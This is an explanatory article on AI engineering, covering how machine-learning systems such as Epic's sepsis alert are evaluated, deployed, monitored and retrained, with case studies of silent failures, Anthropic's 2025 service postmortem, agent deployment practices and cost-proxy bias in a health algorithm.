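# AI engineering: how machine-learning systems fail, and how designers trade robustness, security and performance

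## What is AI engineering?

AI engineering is the practice of building, deploying and maintaining software with machine-learned components so that it works in real use. Bass, Lu and colleagues, in their 2025 textbook *Engineering AI Systems*, treat it as software engineering applied to AI systems. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense, defines the field more broadly. In *AI Engineering*, a talk for the institute, Dzombak (2021) adds systems thinking, computer science and human-centred design. Engineers still dispute how much of the discipline is new.

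Hundreds of US hospitals use a system of this kind to alert staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model from Epic, a company that sells electronic health records, estimates the risk of sepsis from data in a patient's record. The software sends an alert when the estimate passes a threshold.

### How a model learns from data

A programmer could write a sepsis alert as a set of rules, such as warning when a patient's temperature and heart rate both exceed set values. In machine learning, engineers instead collect past cases, each pairing inputs (the patient's record) with a label (whether the patient developed sepsis). An algorithm then searches for the numbers that let a model best predict the label from the inputs.

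The first version of Epic's model was a penalised logistic regression, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. This is one of the simplest kinds of model. It turns the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, which here include demographic details, laboratory results and medication, into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are the model's parameters. A typical training program starts from arbitrary values and computes a "loss", a number that grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the known outcomes. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this until the loss stops falling. "Penalised" means that large weights also raise the loss, which keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in the training cases. Neural networks learn in much the same way, but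 they can have billions of parameters arranged in layers, so a person can no longer tell the effect of one input by looking at one weight.

Gaston (2021), in *The Beginnings of AI Engineering*, contrasts ordinary software, in which a programmer gives explicit instructions, with machine learning, in which behaviour comes from data and is opaque and hard to predict. In a model that scores hospital patients, for example, nobody decides how much a given laboratory value should count, so an engineer has no line-by-line specification to check the model against. Pons and Ozkaya (2019), in *Priority Quality Attributes for Engineering AI-enabled Systems*, accept this for the model itself but argue that engineers can still know the quality goals of the whole system in advance. A hospital cannot write down the right score for every future patient, but before training starts it can require that the alert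 flag eight cases in ten and reach a nurse within a minute.

### What a test score measures

A model can score well on its training cases by memorising them, so engineers keep some cases back and test on those. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the logic of this "holdout method". For a model $f$ and a test set $D_e$ of inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the measured error is the average

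$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $\ell$ scores a single prediction. If $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, accuracy is $1 - \hat{R}(f)$. What the hospital wants to know is the expected error, the average over all the patients the model could meet. The measured error is a sound estimate of it under three conditions:

- The test data are independent of the model. If test cases slip into training, which engineers call data leakage, the score usually comes out too high.
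- The test cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The estimate then holds for new patients from that same distribution and for no others.
- There are enough test cases.

Freiesleben and Zezulka add that weaker versions of these conditions can suffice for some purposes, often at the price of a larger test set.

The third condition is stricter than it looks when the event is rare. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis. An alert that never fires is right about the other 950 and has an accuracy of 95%. A second alert fires for 200 patients, 40 of them correctly. It misses 10 cases and raises 160 false alarms, so its accuracy is only 83%, though it is plainly the more useful of the two. Two other measures bring this out:

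$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true alerts}}{\text{all alerts}} = \frac{40}{200} = 20\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{true alerts}}{\text{all cases}} = \frac{40}{50} = 80\%$$

The usual margin of error for a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ cases is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This is roughly 2 percentage points for the accuracy, measured on 1,000 cases, and 11 points for the recall, measured on 50 patients.

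Precision also depends on where the alert is used. Suppose the second alert is moved to a ward where 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, and it flags the same shares of sick and healthy patients as before. For every 1,000 patients, it gives 8 true alerts and about 167 false ones, so precision falls from 20% to under 5% even though the model has not changed. This is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use.

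Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, measured the "accuracy trap" on real data. On bank marketing records in which few customers say yes, their model reached an accuracy of 0.90. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which counts all four kinds of right and wrong answer and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, was only 0.45. Accuracy also ignores how confident a model is. In a car-grading task, a decision tree was slightly more accurate than a random forest, which combines many trees (0.917 against 0.904). But the tree's log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was about nine times worse (3.00 against 0.34). The more accurate model would therefore be a poor choice for someone who relies on its stated probabilities, such as a doctor reading "90% risk" on a screen.

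Epic's alert has had the same problems with real patients. Research on admitted patients found that the first version had a recall of 33% and a precision of 12% at standard thresholds. The second version did better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reported an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. Precision was still low, the model raised many alerts, and results varied widely between institutions.

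A model's measured performance also depends heavily on what the evaluators count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5% when it counted each hospital stay once. When it counted each prediction separately, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the precision to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Counting each prediction is closer to what staff experience, unless the hospital silences repeated alerts.

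### Qualities of the whole system

These figures depend not only on the model but also on the threshold, the data feed and which patients the hospital admits. An AI-enabled system is a software system with at least one machine-learned component, together with the data, code, hardware and people around it. In *What is Really Different in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems?*, Ozkaya (2021) stresses that teams have to develop, deploy and sustain the AI component along with the rest of the system. Sculley and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that the model code is often a small part of the total. In the hospital, the rest of the system includes the link to the laboratory, the screen that shows the warning and the nurse who decides whether to act on it.

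A quality attribute is a property that a system should have beyond its basic function, such as accuracy, speed, cost, security or interpretability. Bass and colleagues insist that quality attributes be measurable or testable. "Highly available", for example, is too vague to be a requirement until someone states the conditions, the threat and the response that the system must give. They also observe that software engineers mostly use "performance" to mean efficiency, AI specialists use it to mean accuracy, and people who run deployment pipelines use it to mean how quickly a change reaches users.

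Robustness, reliability and security are easy to run together, and the sepsis alert helps to separate them.

**Robustness** is how well a system keeps its performance when inputs or conditions change, whether by chance or because of an attacker. A robust alert still flags most cases after the laboratory replaces its analysers, or when a new hospital with older patients installs it.

**Reliability** is how consistently and predictably a system works over repeated use, as distinct from its average success. For example, two alerts might both catch 80% of cases over five weeks, with the same number of cases each week. One catches 80% every week, while the other catches every case for four weeks and none in the fifth because a data feed has stopped. Staff can plan around the first alert's steady miss rate, but not around the second's sudden failure.

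**Security** means protecting the whole system from people who try to misdirect it, corrupt it or extract its secrets. It overlaps with robustness when an attacker alters a patient's record to suppress a warning, but it also covers attacks that change no predictions, such as copying patient data out of the system. Gaston sorts attacks by whether they make a model learn, do or reveal the wrong thing.

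### Where the discipline came from

The Software Engineering Institute, founded in 1984, helped to formalise software engineering in that decade and describes its work on AI engineering as a similar effort (Software Engineering Institute, 2022). In 2019 it held a workshop on AI engineering for defence and national security, and Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya published eleven "foundational practices" for decision makers in *AI Engineering*. The first is to make sure that the problem can and should be solved with AI, and that no simpler solution exists. Others are to choose algorithms for what the model must do rather than for their popularity, to keep track of which data and which model version produced an output, and to design for uncertain results. The advice comes from experience rather than experiments. For instance, *AI Engineering* gives no data for its warning that teams underestimate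 the resources they need "nine out of ten times".

The SEI then announced a national initiative in October 2020, with funding and guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The motive, according to the announcement in AIwire, *Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute to Lead National AI Engineering Initiative* (2020), was that developers often deployed AI solutions quickly, and others then found them hard to replicate, verify and validate.

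Out of the 2019 workshop came three "pillars", and the SEI published a white paper on each in mid-2021. Edwards (2021), in *Carnegie Mellon's SEI Unveils White Papers on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering*, summarises them:

- *Human-centred AI* deals with the context in which people use a system, the division of work between people and machines, and critical oversight. For the sepsis alert, this is where the weary nurse with 24 false alarms belongs.
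- *Scalable AI* covers the management of data and models, the infrastructure and algorithms beneath them, and the spread of AI development across a large organisation.
- *Robust and secure AI* covers the testing and evaluation of systems, their robustness, and design against attack.

The white papers mostly set out open questions, and some of the basic ones stayed open for years. In 2023, the SEI and the Defense Department launched a joint centre to study whether people's trust in AI systems matches what the systems can do. At the time, there were no established standards for measuring such trust, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*.

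### Building on foundation models

The phrase has since gained a second meaning. In *AI Engineering*, a widely read book of 2025, Huyen uses it for building applications with ready-made foundation models. A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on vast and mostly unlabelled data, so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Large language models, which produce text, are the best-known kind.

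*The AI Engineering Stack*, an excerpt from Huyen's book, lists three differences between AI engineering and earlier machine-learning engineering. First, the team uses a model that someone else has trained, so its work shifts from training a model to adapting one, either by putting instructions and context in the prompt or by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights. Second, the models are larger and slower, so the cost of running them matters more. Third, their outputs are open-ended. An engineer can check a spam filter's answer, "spam" or "not spam", against a label, but a model that summarises a patient's notes could produce countless acceptable summaries, too many to list in advance and check against.

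Even when questions have right answers, a model's score depends partly on the prompt. Huyen recalls that when Google launched Gemini in December 2023, changing the prompting technique raised its largest version's score from 83.7% to 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Google compared Gemini with ChatGPT using a different technique for each model. When both prompts included the same five examples, ChatGPT scored higher.

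Many AI engineers in this second sense came from ordinary software. In a 2026 survey with 1,048 responses, presented by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), over half of respondents with more than ten years in software had worked in AI for three years or less. The sample leans towards people from software, so it describes them better than the whole profession.

The two meanings overlap in most of the daily work. Both kinds of engineer build larger systems around a component whose behaviour nobody explicitly programmed, and both have to test it, monitor it in use and keep its cost down. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, draws on the SEI's three pillars to describe agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command line or a database. Alenezi argues that correctness for agents is a rate, no longer pass or fail. Success on 94% of tasks may be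 fine in one setting and useless in another. The sepsis alert already had to be judged by its success rate too.

The practical difference is how much the engineer controls. A team that trained its own sepsis model can inspect the data and retrain the model, but a team that uses a provider's language model often can do neither. The provider may also update the model that the application depends on.

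### The qualities that compete

Under either meaning, quality requirements often conflict. For example, lowering the alert threshold lets the system catch more cases of sepsis, but usually means that a larger share of its alarms are false. Bass and colleagues say that designers make such trade-offs whether or not they realize it. Gaston, who directed the SEI's AI division, told a workshop in November 2021 that engineers need to move "beyond accuracy" and understand a whole range of trade-offs. His slide lists eight qualities, shown here with what each could mean for the hospital.

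| Quality in Gaston's list | For a sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Task accuracy | How many cases it flags, and how many of its alerts are right |
| Business or mission case | Whether earlier treatment repays the money and staff time |
| Robustness | Whether it still works at another hospital or with new equipment |
| Computational cost of training | The computing needed to fit the model, and to refit it later |
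| Computational cost of inference | The computing needed for each new risk score |
| Deployment form factor | Whether it fits the cost, size, weight and power limits of a bedside device |
| Risk, threat and resilience | Who might attack it, and how the ward copes when it fails |
| Interpretability and explainability | Whether a doctor can see why it flagged this patient |

The list ends in an ellipsis and omits privacy, which Pons and Ozkaya had included among their five priorities two years earlier.

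## What does a working AI system need that a research prototype lacks?

A research prototype can be as little as a table of past cases, a script that trains a model on them and a score on held-out data. A hospital that wants to use the sepsis alert on its wards needs six working parts:

- *Data collection* gathers laboratory results and vital signs as they arrive.
- A *training pipeline* turns stored records into inputs and labels, and fits the model.
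- *Serving* software runs the model on current patients and delivers the scores.
- *Monitoring* shows whether the scores are still any good.
- A *fallback* keeps the ward safe when they are not.
- *Retraining* replaces the model as patients and equipment change.

Many failures start when one of these parts relies on something that another no longer supplies. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes this problem as "technical debt", a term Ward Cunningham coined in 1992 for the extra work that moving fast in software creates later. A team that skips tests or documentation saves time now but makes later changes slower and riskier. Machine-learning systems have this ordinary debt and a second kind in their data, which is harder to find because a compiler can list which code depends on which other code, but few tools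 do the same for data. The argument rests on experience at Google rather than on measurements, and Sculley and colleagues concede that the metaphor gives teams no number to track.

### Data collection and training

A model's inputs often come from equipment or software that another team owns. Suppose a ward's thermometers read half a degree low while the hospital was collecting its training data. The model learns from the low readings. When a technician later recalibrates the thermometers, every patient seems half a degree warmer and the number of alerts jumps, even though the data have improved. Sculley and colleagues advise teams to freeze a copy of such an input and switch to the new version only after testing it, although the frozen copy becomes outdated.

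Inputs that add almost nothing to a model's accuracy can do damage too. In one of their examples, a company moves to a new system of product numbers and leaves both old and new numbers in its model. The model keeps relying on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills them in, and the predictions go wrong. Teams can find such inputs by removing each input in turn and checking whether accuracy falls.

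The deeper difficulty is entanglement, which Sculley and colleagues sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A small calculation shows how it arises. Let $z$ be the severity of an infection, with variance 1, and let two laboratory tests measure it with independent errors of variance $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. The best linear estimate of $z$ gives test $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{1 + 1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

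If both error variances are 1, each test gets a weight of 1/3. Suppose the laboratory then buys a better analyser for the first test, and its error variance falls to 1/4. The best weights become 2/3 and 1/6, so the second test's weight should halve even though that test hasn't changed. If the team keeps the old weights, the mean squared error falls from 0.33 to 0.25, but retraining would reduce it to 0.17.

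Real models have hundreds of inputs, and the same thing happens when engineers add an input, drop one, or change how they select the training data. They therefore cannot improve one piece and test it alone. The problem is worse when one model builds on another's output. If a team builds a small model that corrects the adult sepsis score for children, any later improvement to the adult model may make the correction inaccurate. With several such layers, a team can reach a point where improving any single model makes the whole system less accurate.

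### Serving

The training pipeline and the live system often prepare the same data with different code. Engineers call the resulting mismatch training-serving skew. It is a distribution shift caused by the hospital's own software rather than by a change in its patients.

Suppose the sepsis model uses the level of lactate in the blood, with a weight of 0.8 per unit, and some patients have had no lactate test. The training pipeline fills the gap with the average value, 2.0. Another engineer wrote the live software, which fills it with 0. For one such patient, the weighted sum inside the logistic formula is −1.39 with the training code. The live code leaves out $0.8 \times 2.0 = 1.6$, so the sum drops to −2.99:

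$$p_{\text{training}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.39}} \approx 20\% \qquad p_{\text{live}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{2.99}} \approx 5\%$$

If the alert threshold is 10%, this patient gets no alert. Every test on held-out data still passes, because those tests use the training code. The safest remedy is to run the same preparation code in training and in the live system. Where that is impossible, engineers can save a sample of live inputs and compare them with what the training pipeline would have produced from the same records. Sometimes the mismatch is deliberate. Sculley and colleagues describe an input that does not exist in the live system, so engineers have to substitute two others.

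The model's outputs also create dependencies. Suppose the hospital writes each risk score to a shared log, and the team that plans intensive-care beds starts reading it without telling anyone. When the sepsis team retrains its model and the scores shift, the bed forecasts change too, and neither team knows why. Sculley and colleagues call such users "undeclared consumers". They propose restricting access so that anyone who wants the scores has to ask.

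A language model's output may be unreadable to the program that has to use it. An agent that books a bed, for example, has to produce a request in an exact format, with every field present. Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentFixer* that parsing problems, such as malformed output or missing fields, were the largest single source of task failures in IBM's production agents, causing nearly 38% of them. The figure comes from a single agent system, IBM CUGA, so it shows that formatting errors can be a leading cause of failure, but not how common they are in general. Smaller models tend to be more prone to these errors, which matters to firms that choose them to save money.

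Agents also need a place to save their work. Companies usually run them in containers, packages of software that a platform can stop, delete and replace at any moment, even when an agent is halfway through a task or waiting for a person's approval. Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, examined 433 open-source agent systems built on LangGraph, a popular agent framework. Of the 265 that need to keep conversations or other state between requests, 37.4% lose it when the software restarts and 41.5% lose it when the platform replaces the container.

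They then tested these readings of the code on 12 running systems by restarting, killing and replacing containers. Of the 16 failures they had predicted, 14 occurred. The other two predictions were for a single system, whose deployed software had safeguards that did not appear in its public code.

Saving an agent's state does not prevent every failure. An interrupted agent repeats its current step when it resumes, so it may send a payment or an email twice. Shutdown time limits can also conflict. LangGraph's production server allows up to 180 seconds to finish running work before it shuts down, while Docker, a common container platform, by default kills a container 10 seconds after telling it to stop. All eight systems in which Mastouri and colleagues could check this had kept the 10-second limit. Each product works as documented, but the combination can cut off work before it finishes. The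 sample covers only public projects that use one framework, so company systems may do better or worse.

### What teams fail to tell each other

Data scientists usually train the model, software engineers fit it into a product, and operations staff run it. *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, 2021) studied "mismatches" between these groups, meaning false assumptions that shared information would have prevented. The researchers interviewed 20 practitioners between November 2019 and July 2020 and collected 140 mismatches, which involved 232 instances of missing information. They sorted these instances into seven categories and 34 more specific attributes.

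| What the missing information concerned | Share | Most common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 36% | Test cases and data; specifications of its interface |
| Operational environment | 16% | Logs, measurements and user feedback from live use |
| Task and purpose | 15% | The business goal the model should serve |
| Raw data | 10% | How, when and where the data originated |
| Development environment | 9% | Programming languages, tools and libraries |
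| Operational data | 8% | Statistics on live data to compare with the training data |
| Training data | 6% | The steps from raw data to training data |

In the interviews, one data scientist described a typical assignment as "we have a lot of data. Go do some data science to it". A software engineer traced odd failures to differences in how two programming languages handle decimal numbers. An operations specialist described models that had relied on a long data pipeline in the laboratory and then had to work directly from sensor data. Someone had to rebuild the pipeline, and a mistake at any step could introduce training-serving skew.

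Lewis and colleagues then asked 31 people, 15 of them from the interviews, to rate how important it was to share each kind of information. Respondents rated almost everything as important, but their priorities differed by role. Data scientists put the model's evaluation results first. Software engineers put test cases, known limitations and guidance on reading the output in joint first place. Measurements from live use received the most "not important" ratings, although they had caused 20 of the mismatches. Lewis and colleagues suspect this is because few operations staff answered. When asked to suggest someone in operations, most interviewees could not name anyone on their team.

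The study covers only problems that better communication would have solved, and leaves out others, such as having too little data. Its percentages are therefore shares of communication failures, and can't show how large a part of all failures those are. The interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts, and most were data scientists.

The proposed remedy is seven machine-readable files, one for each category. A program could then compare the memory a model needs with the memory the server has, and warn the team before release. Training people in both machine learning and software engineering should also help. *Beyond Models* (Mashmool, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) followed 26 master's students who built a film recommender at the University of Bremen. It attributes their trouble with early design decisions, combining models and managing data largely to uneven skills in the two fields.

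### Silent failure

Ordinary software often crashes or displays an error when it breaks, but a model that receives bad data usually returns a normal-looking answer. This is a silent failure, in which the outputs stay well-formed while their quality falls. In the lactate example, 5% is a valid risk score, and no program can tell from the number alone that it should have been 20%.

Language models can make such failures harder to spot, because they turn errors into readable text. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner summaries. A fault in the logging code once saved an error page where the system expected news. The language model read the error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There was no such crisis, and all the automated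 tests passed.

Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 silent failures that lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the output caught about 70% of them, even though the system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic checks of single pieces of code). Wu included only failures that had got past the automatic checks, so the count leaves out faults the tests caught in time and can't show how useful the tests were. The study covers one system with one operator, who classified the incidents with an AI assistant and without independent coders.

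A review of 15 of the incidents showed that the system's written rules had prevented none of them, but once Wu added rules based on what went wrong, they blocked 87% of repeats. Sixty-seven checks had never worked because they had been running empty commands for months. Wu now breaks the system on purpose to confirm that each alarm goes off.

### Monitoring for drift

A team has to monitor the data and the predictions as well as the infrastructure to catch silent failures, because a server can answer every request within a second while its model gets steadily worse. Ozkaya recommends monitoring the quality of the data, the model, the software and the service separately.

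The simplest check compares incoming data with the training data. Lewis and colleagues propose a chi-square test, which adds up the differences between the observed counts $O_k$ and the expected counts $E_k$ over a set of groups:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_k \frac{(O_k - E_k)^2}{E_k}$$

Suppose 30% of the patients in the training data were under 50, 40% were between 50 and 70, and 30% were older. If the mix of ages were unchanged, the last 1,000 patients would include about 300, 400 and 300 from these groups, but the actual counts are 240, 390 and 370. Squaring each difference, dividing it by the expected count and adding the results gives $12 + 0.25 + 16.3 \approx 28.6$. With three groups, this sum would exceed 6.0 by chance only one time in twenty, so the mix of ages has almost certainly changed.

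The test can set off an alarm over a change too small to matter. With 100,000 patients, a shift of half a percentage point from the youngest group to the oldest gives a value of about 16.7, which sets off the same alarm although the shift would hardly affect the sepsis alert. The test can also miss a change that matters, because the link between symptoms and sepsis may change while the mix of patients stays the same.

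Sculley and colleagues suggest checking whether the predicted number of cases roughly matches the observed number, as it should in a working system. A useless model that gives everyone the average risk would also pass, but the check is easy to run and catches many problems, especially when engineers apply it to subgroups.

The lactate fault shows why subgroups matter. In a hypothetical hospital, 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Of the 300 patients who have had no lactate test, 15 develop it, but the fault cuts their average predicted risk from 5% to about 1%. Across the whole hospital, the model predicts 38 cases and staff see 50. Chance could produce that gap, but it would almost never produce the gap among the 300 untested patients, where the model predicts 3 cases and staff see 15.

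This check needs the true outcomes, which can arrive late. Whether a patient developed sepsis is usually clear within days, but an agent that prepares insurance requests may get no feedback until a claim fails. In the meantime, teams can set limits on what the system does. If the sepsis alert normally fires for 20% of patients and one morning fires for 60%, the software should notify an engineer before nurses start to ignore the alerts. Sculley and colleagues advise setting the limits wide enough that ordinary variation does not trigger them. They also want alarms about upstream problems, such as a fault in the laboratory's data feed, to reach the people who run the model.

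### Staged release, rollback and fallback

New versions can introduce new faults, so careful teams release them in stages. They give the new version to a small "canary" group first, compare its results with everyone else's, and widen the release if nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, they roll back to the previous version. Rolling back a model works only if the team has kept the old model together with its data-preparation code and alert threshold.

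Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, had these safeguards in August 2025 and still served degraded answers for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the failures in unusual detail. It covers one company and three bugs, none of them in the models' weights.

- *Misrouted requests.* From 5 August, a bug sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change to the balancing of traffic on 29 August made this worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a much worse time than others.
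- *Corrupted output.* From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally made very unlikely pieces of text probable, and Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.
- *Lost words.* To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable next words, and a fault in the compiler sometimes made it drop the best one. A workaround from December 2024 for a related problem had been hiding the fault by accident. Engineers removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the cause.

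Users complained from early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. Ordinary testing would have missed the first bug at the start, when it affected 0.8% of requests. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. A fault in 0.8% of requests lowers the score by at most 0.64 points, even if it ruins every answer it affects. At 16%, the loss could reach nearly 13 points and would be easy to see, but only in a test that runs on the live servers and passes through the faulty routing. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems. It also admits that its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hid the damage. Privacy rules also slowed the search by limiting which conversations engineers could read.

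Rollback worked once the engineers knew what to undo. They reversed the faulty setting on 2 September and began rolling back the change to word selection two days later, but the routing bug needed a new fix.

While a system is down or under suspicion, people need something else to rely on. On the ward, this may be the routine checks that nurses made before the alert existed, provided they still know how to do them. An automatic fallback needs to alert someone when it starts. One component in Wu's assistant was designed to switch to a mode without its usual filter if it could not find a file. When this happened, it recorded the switch in a log that nobody read, so the filter stayed off for five days.

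### Retraining and feedback

Many companies automatically retrain their models to correct for drift. Ozkaya objects that a typical automated pipeline only refits the same model to newer data. It treats new records like the original ones, keeps the old settings and has no information about why the model did badly. A data scientist would first compare the old and new data, look at which errors do the most harm and then decide which records to use. Ozkaya's team wants to build these steps into the pipeline. The alert threshold also needs to be rechecked, since one that suited the old model may give too many or too few alerts with the new one.

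A model in use also changes the data used to train its successor. Suppose that 100 patients share a pattern of symptoms and that 40 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. The alert fires for all 100, doctors treat them, and only 20 develop sepsis. The records now show a 20% risk for this pattern because they include the effect of the early treatment. If the hospital retrains the model on these records and the alert threshold is 25%, the new model won't flag patients with this pattern, early treatment will stop, and 40 in every 100 will develop sepsis again.

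Sculley and colleagues call this a direct feedback loop. They suggest making some decisions at random, or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. A shop can do this with its recommendations, but a hospital can hardly withhold sepsis warnings at random, so it has to record who received a warning and treatment, and account for that when it retrains the model. Feedback can also occur between systems with no software connection. If two investment firms use models to trade the same shares, a bug in one firm's model moves prices, which changes how the other model trades.

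### How teams keep agents under control

Agents make each of these parts harder to build because their outputs are open-ended and their actions have effects. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines how the people who run agents cope with these difficulties. From April to November 2025, the study surveyed 306 practitioners, picked out 86 systems in production or pilot phases, and interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed systems in depth.

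The deployed agents were simpler than research on agents might suggest. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had set the sequence of tasks in advance and 14 used ready-made models without further training. One AI agent for insurance always checks coverage, then medical necessity, then risks. It has some freedom within each task but cannot change the order. Teams also limited the harm an agent could do. Some agents could read a live system but not change it, and others worked in an isolated copy until their output passed a set of checks.

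Entanglement also takes a new form here. Teams tune their prompts and tests to the habits of one language model, so switching to a newer and better model can break the agent. Some teams therefore keep an old model running next to the new one. Several said one reason they don't fine-tune is that they would have to repeat the work with every upgrade.

Of 31 survey respondents, 74% used human evaluation for their deployed agents, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points even if the sample were random. This most quoted result is presented as the share that depend primarily on human evaluation. Respondents could choose several methods, however, so it doesn't show how many relied on human evaluation most. Just over half used a second language model as a judge. In the interviews, every team that used such a judge also had people review its work, and some sent low-scoring answers to experts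 and spot-checked the rest. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal set of test tasks and relied on user feedback and on comparing versions in live use.

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams make their systems reliable through the design of the whole system, and willingly give up some capability to do so. The interviews support this well, at least for the teams that agreed to talk, which were mostly in the Americas. The exact percentages deserve less weight. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so teams may have loosened their limits on steps.

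### Is this a new kind of engineering?

Engineers disagree about how far this departs from ordinary software work. In a 2020 column for *IEEE Software*, Ozkaya argued that AI systems differ mainly in the quality attributes engineers must design for, and "not necessarily the design and engineering techniques". Nobody can fully specify or verify a large conventional program either, and hidden dependencies troubled programmers long before machine learning. Ozkaya thinks AI makes these problems worse, but that familiar methods still apply. A team that wants to monitor a model or explain its output can begin by separating the model from the rest of the system, as it would with any other component.

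Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, expect software safety methods to fall short for machine learning, just as safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to the new problems of software. A learned model has no modules that an engineer can inspect one at a time, so the cause of an error is hard to locate. Engineers test it on individual cases, which reveals little about the cases they did not think of, and they cannot remove its errors with a short patch.

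The two positions differ less than they seem to. Ozkaya calls existing techniques "essential starting points", and Hendrycks and colleagues reject relying on them exclusively. Alan Brown, writing for BCS, the British professional body for computing, accepts both points, calling AI engineering a new discipline but expecting testing, version control and modular design to survive in adapted form.

They mainly disagree about whether engineers can contain a model's faults by working on the software around it. Much of the recent evidence favours Ozkaya. Misrouted requests, lost state and unreadable output are software faults, and engineers fixed Anthropic's three bugs with ordinary rollbacks and corrections. But researchers who study the software around a model will mostly find faults in that software, and even for those faults, the usual tests were slow to show that answers had got worse.

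Hendrycks and colleagues' position is strongest when the fault lies in the model itself. If a rule-based sepsis alert misses patients who have just had surgery, a programmer can add a rule for them without changing how the alert handles other patients. With a learned model, the team has to find more such patients, retrain the model, and then recheck its performance on everyone else, because retraining changes weights that are used to score all patients.

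## Why do models that pass their tests fail in use?

A learned model can fail in use even when nobody attacks it and the software around it works. Arnold and Toner (2021) sort such failures into three groups in *AI Accidents* and illustrate them with invented scenarios. They wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University.

- *Specification failure:* the system pursues something slightly different from what its designer or operator intended. For example, software that runs power stations for profit wears out the turbines, because its goal leaves out wear.
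- *Robustness failure:* unusual inputs make the system malfunction. A driverless taxi that brakes for human faces stops short beside a bus, because the bus carries an advertisement with a singer's face on it.
- *Assurance failure:* people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

Gaston applied the same groups to 74 real incidents in 2021, using a public database and crediting CSET and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. Hoffmann (2025) reports in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the number of incidents has since surged. Far more organisations now use AI, so the rise does not show that individual systems have become more dangerous.

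This classification describes what went wrong in use. An engineer also needs to know why the tests missed the problem, which can happen for several reasons.

### The wrong target

Training needs a label for every past case, but often nobody has recorded what the designer wants to predict. US health systems want to find patients with complex health needs and offer them extra nursing and appointments. Their records don't include a measure of need, so the developers of one widely used algorithm trained it to predict health costs instead.

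*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's risk scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The health system automatically selected anyone above the 97th percentile for extra help. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

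The gap arises because Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally ill White patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients averaged $8,442 a year in costs and 1.9 chronic illnesses, while White patients averaged $7,540 and 1.2. Spending per illness was therefore very roughly $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. A model that predicts spending well will underestimate the needs of Black patients.

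Testing the model on held-out cases cannot reveal this, because the held-out labels are costs too. Obermeyer and colleagues instead used a separate measure of health, $H$, and asked whether patients with the same risk score $R$ were equally healthy on average:

$$E[H \mid R, \text{White}] = E[H \mid R, \text{Black}]$$

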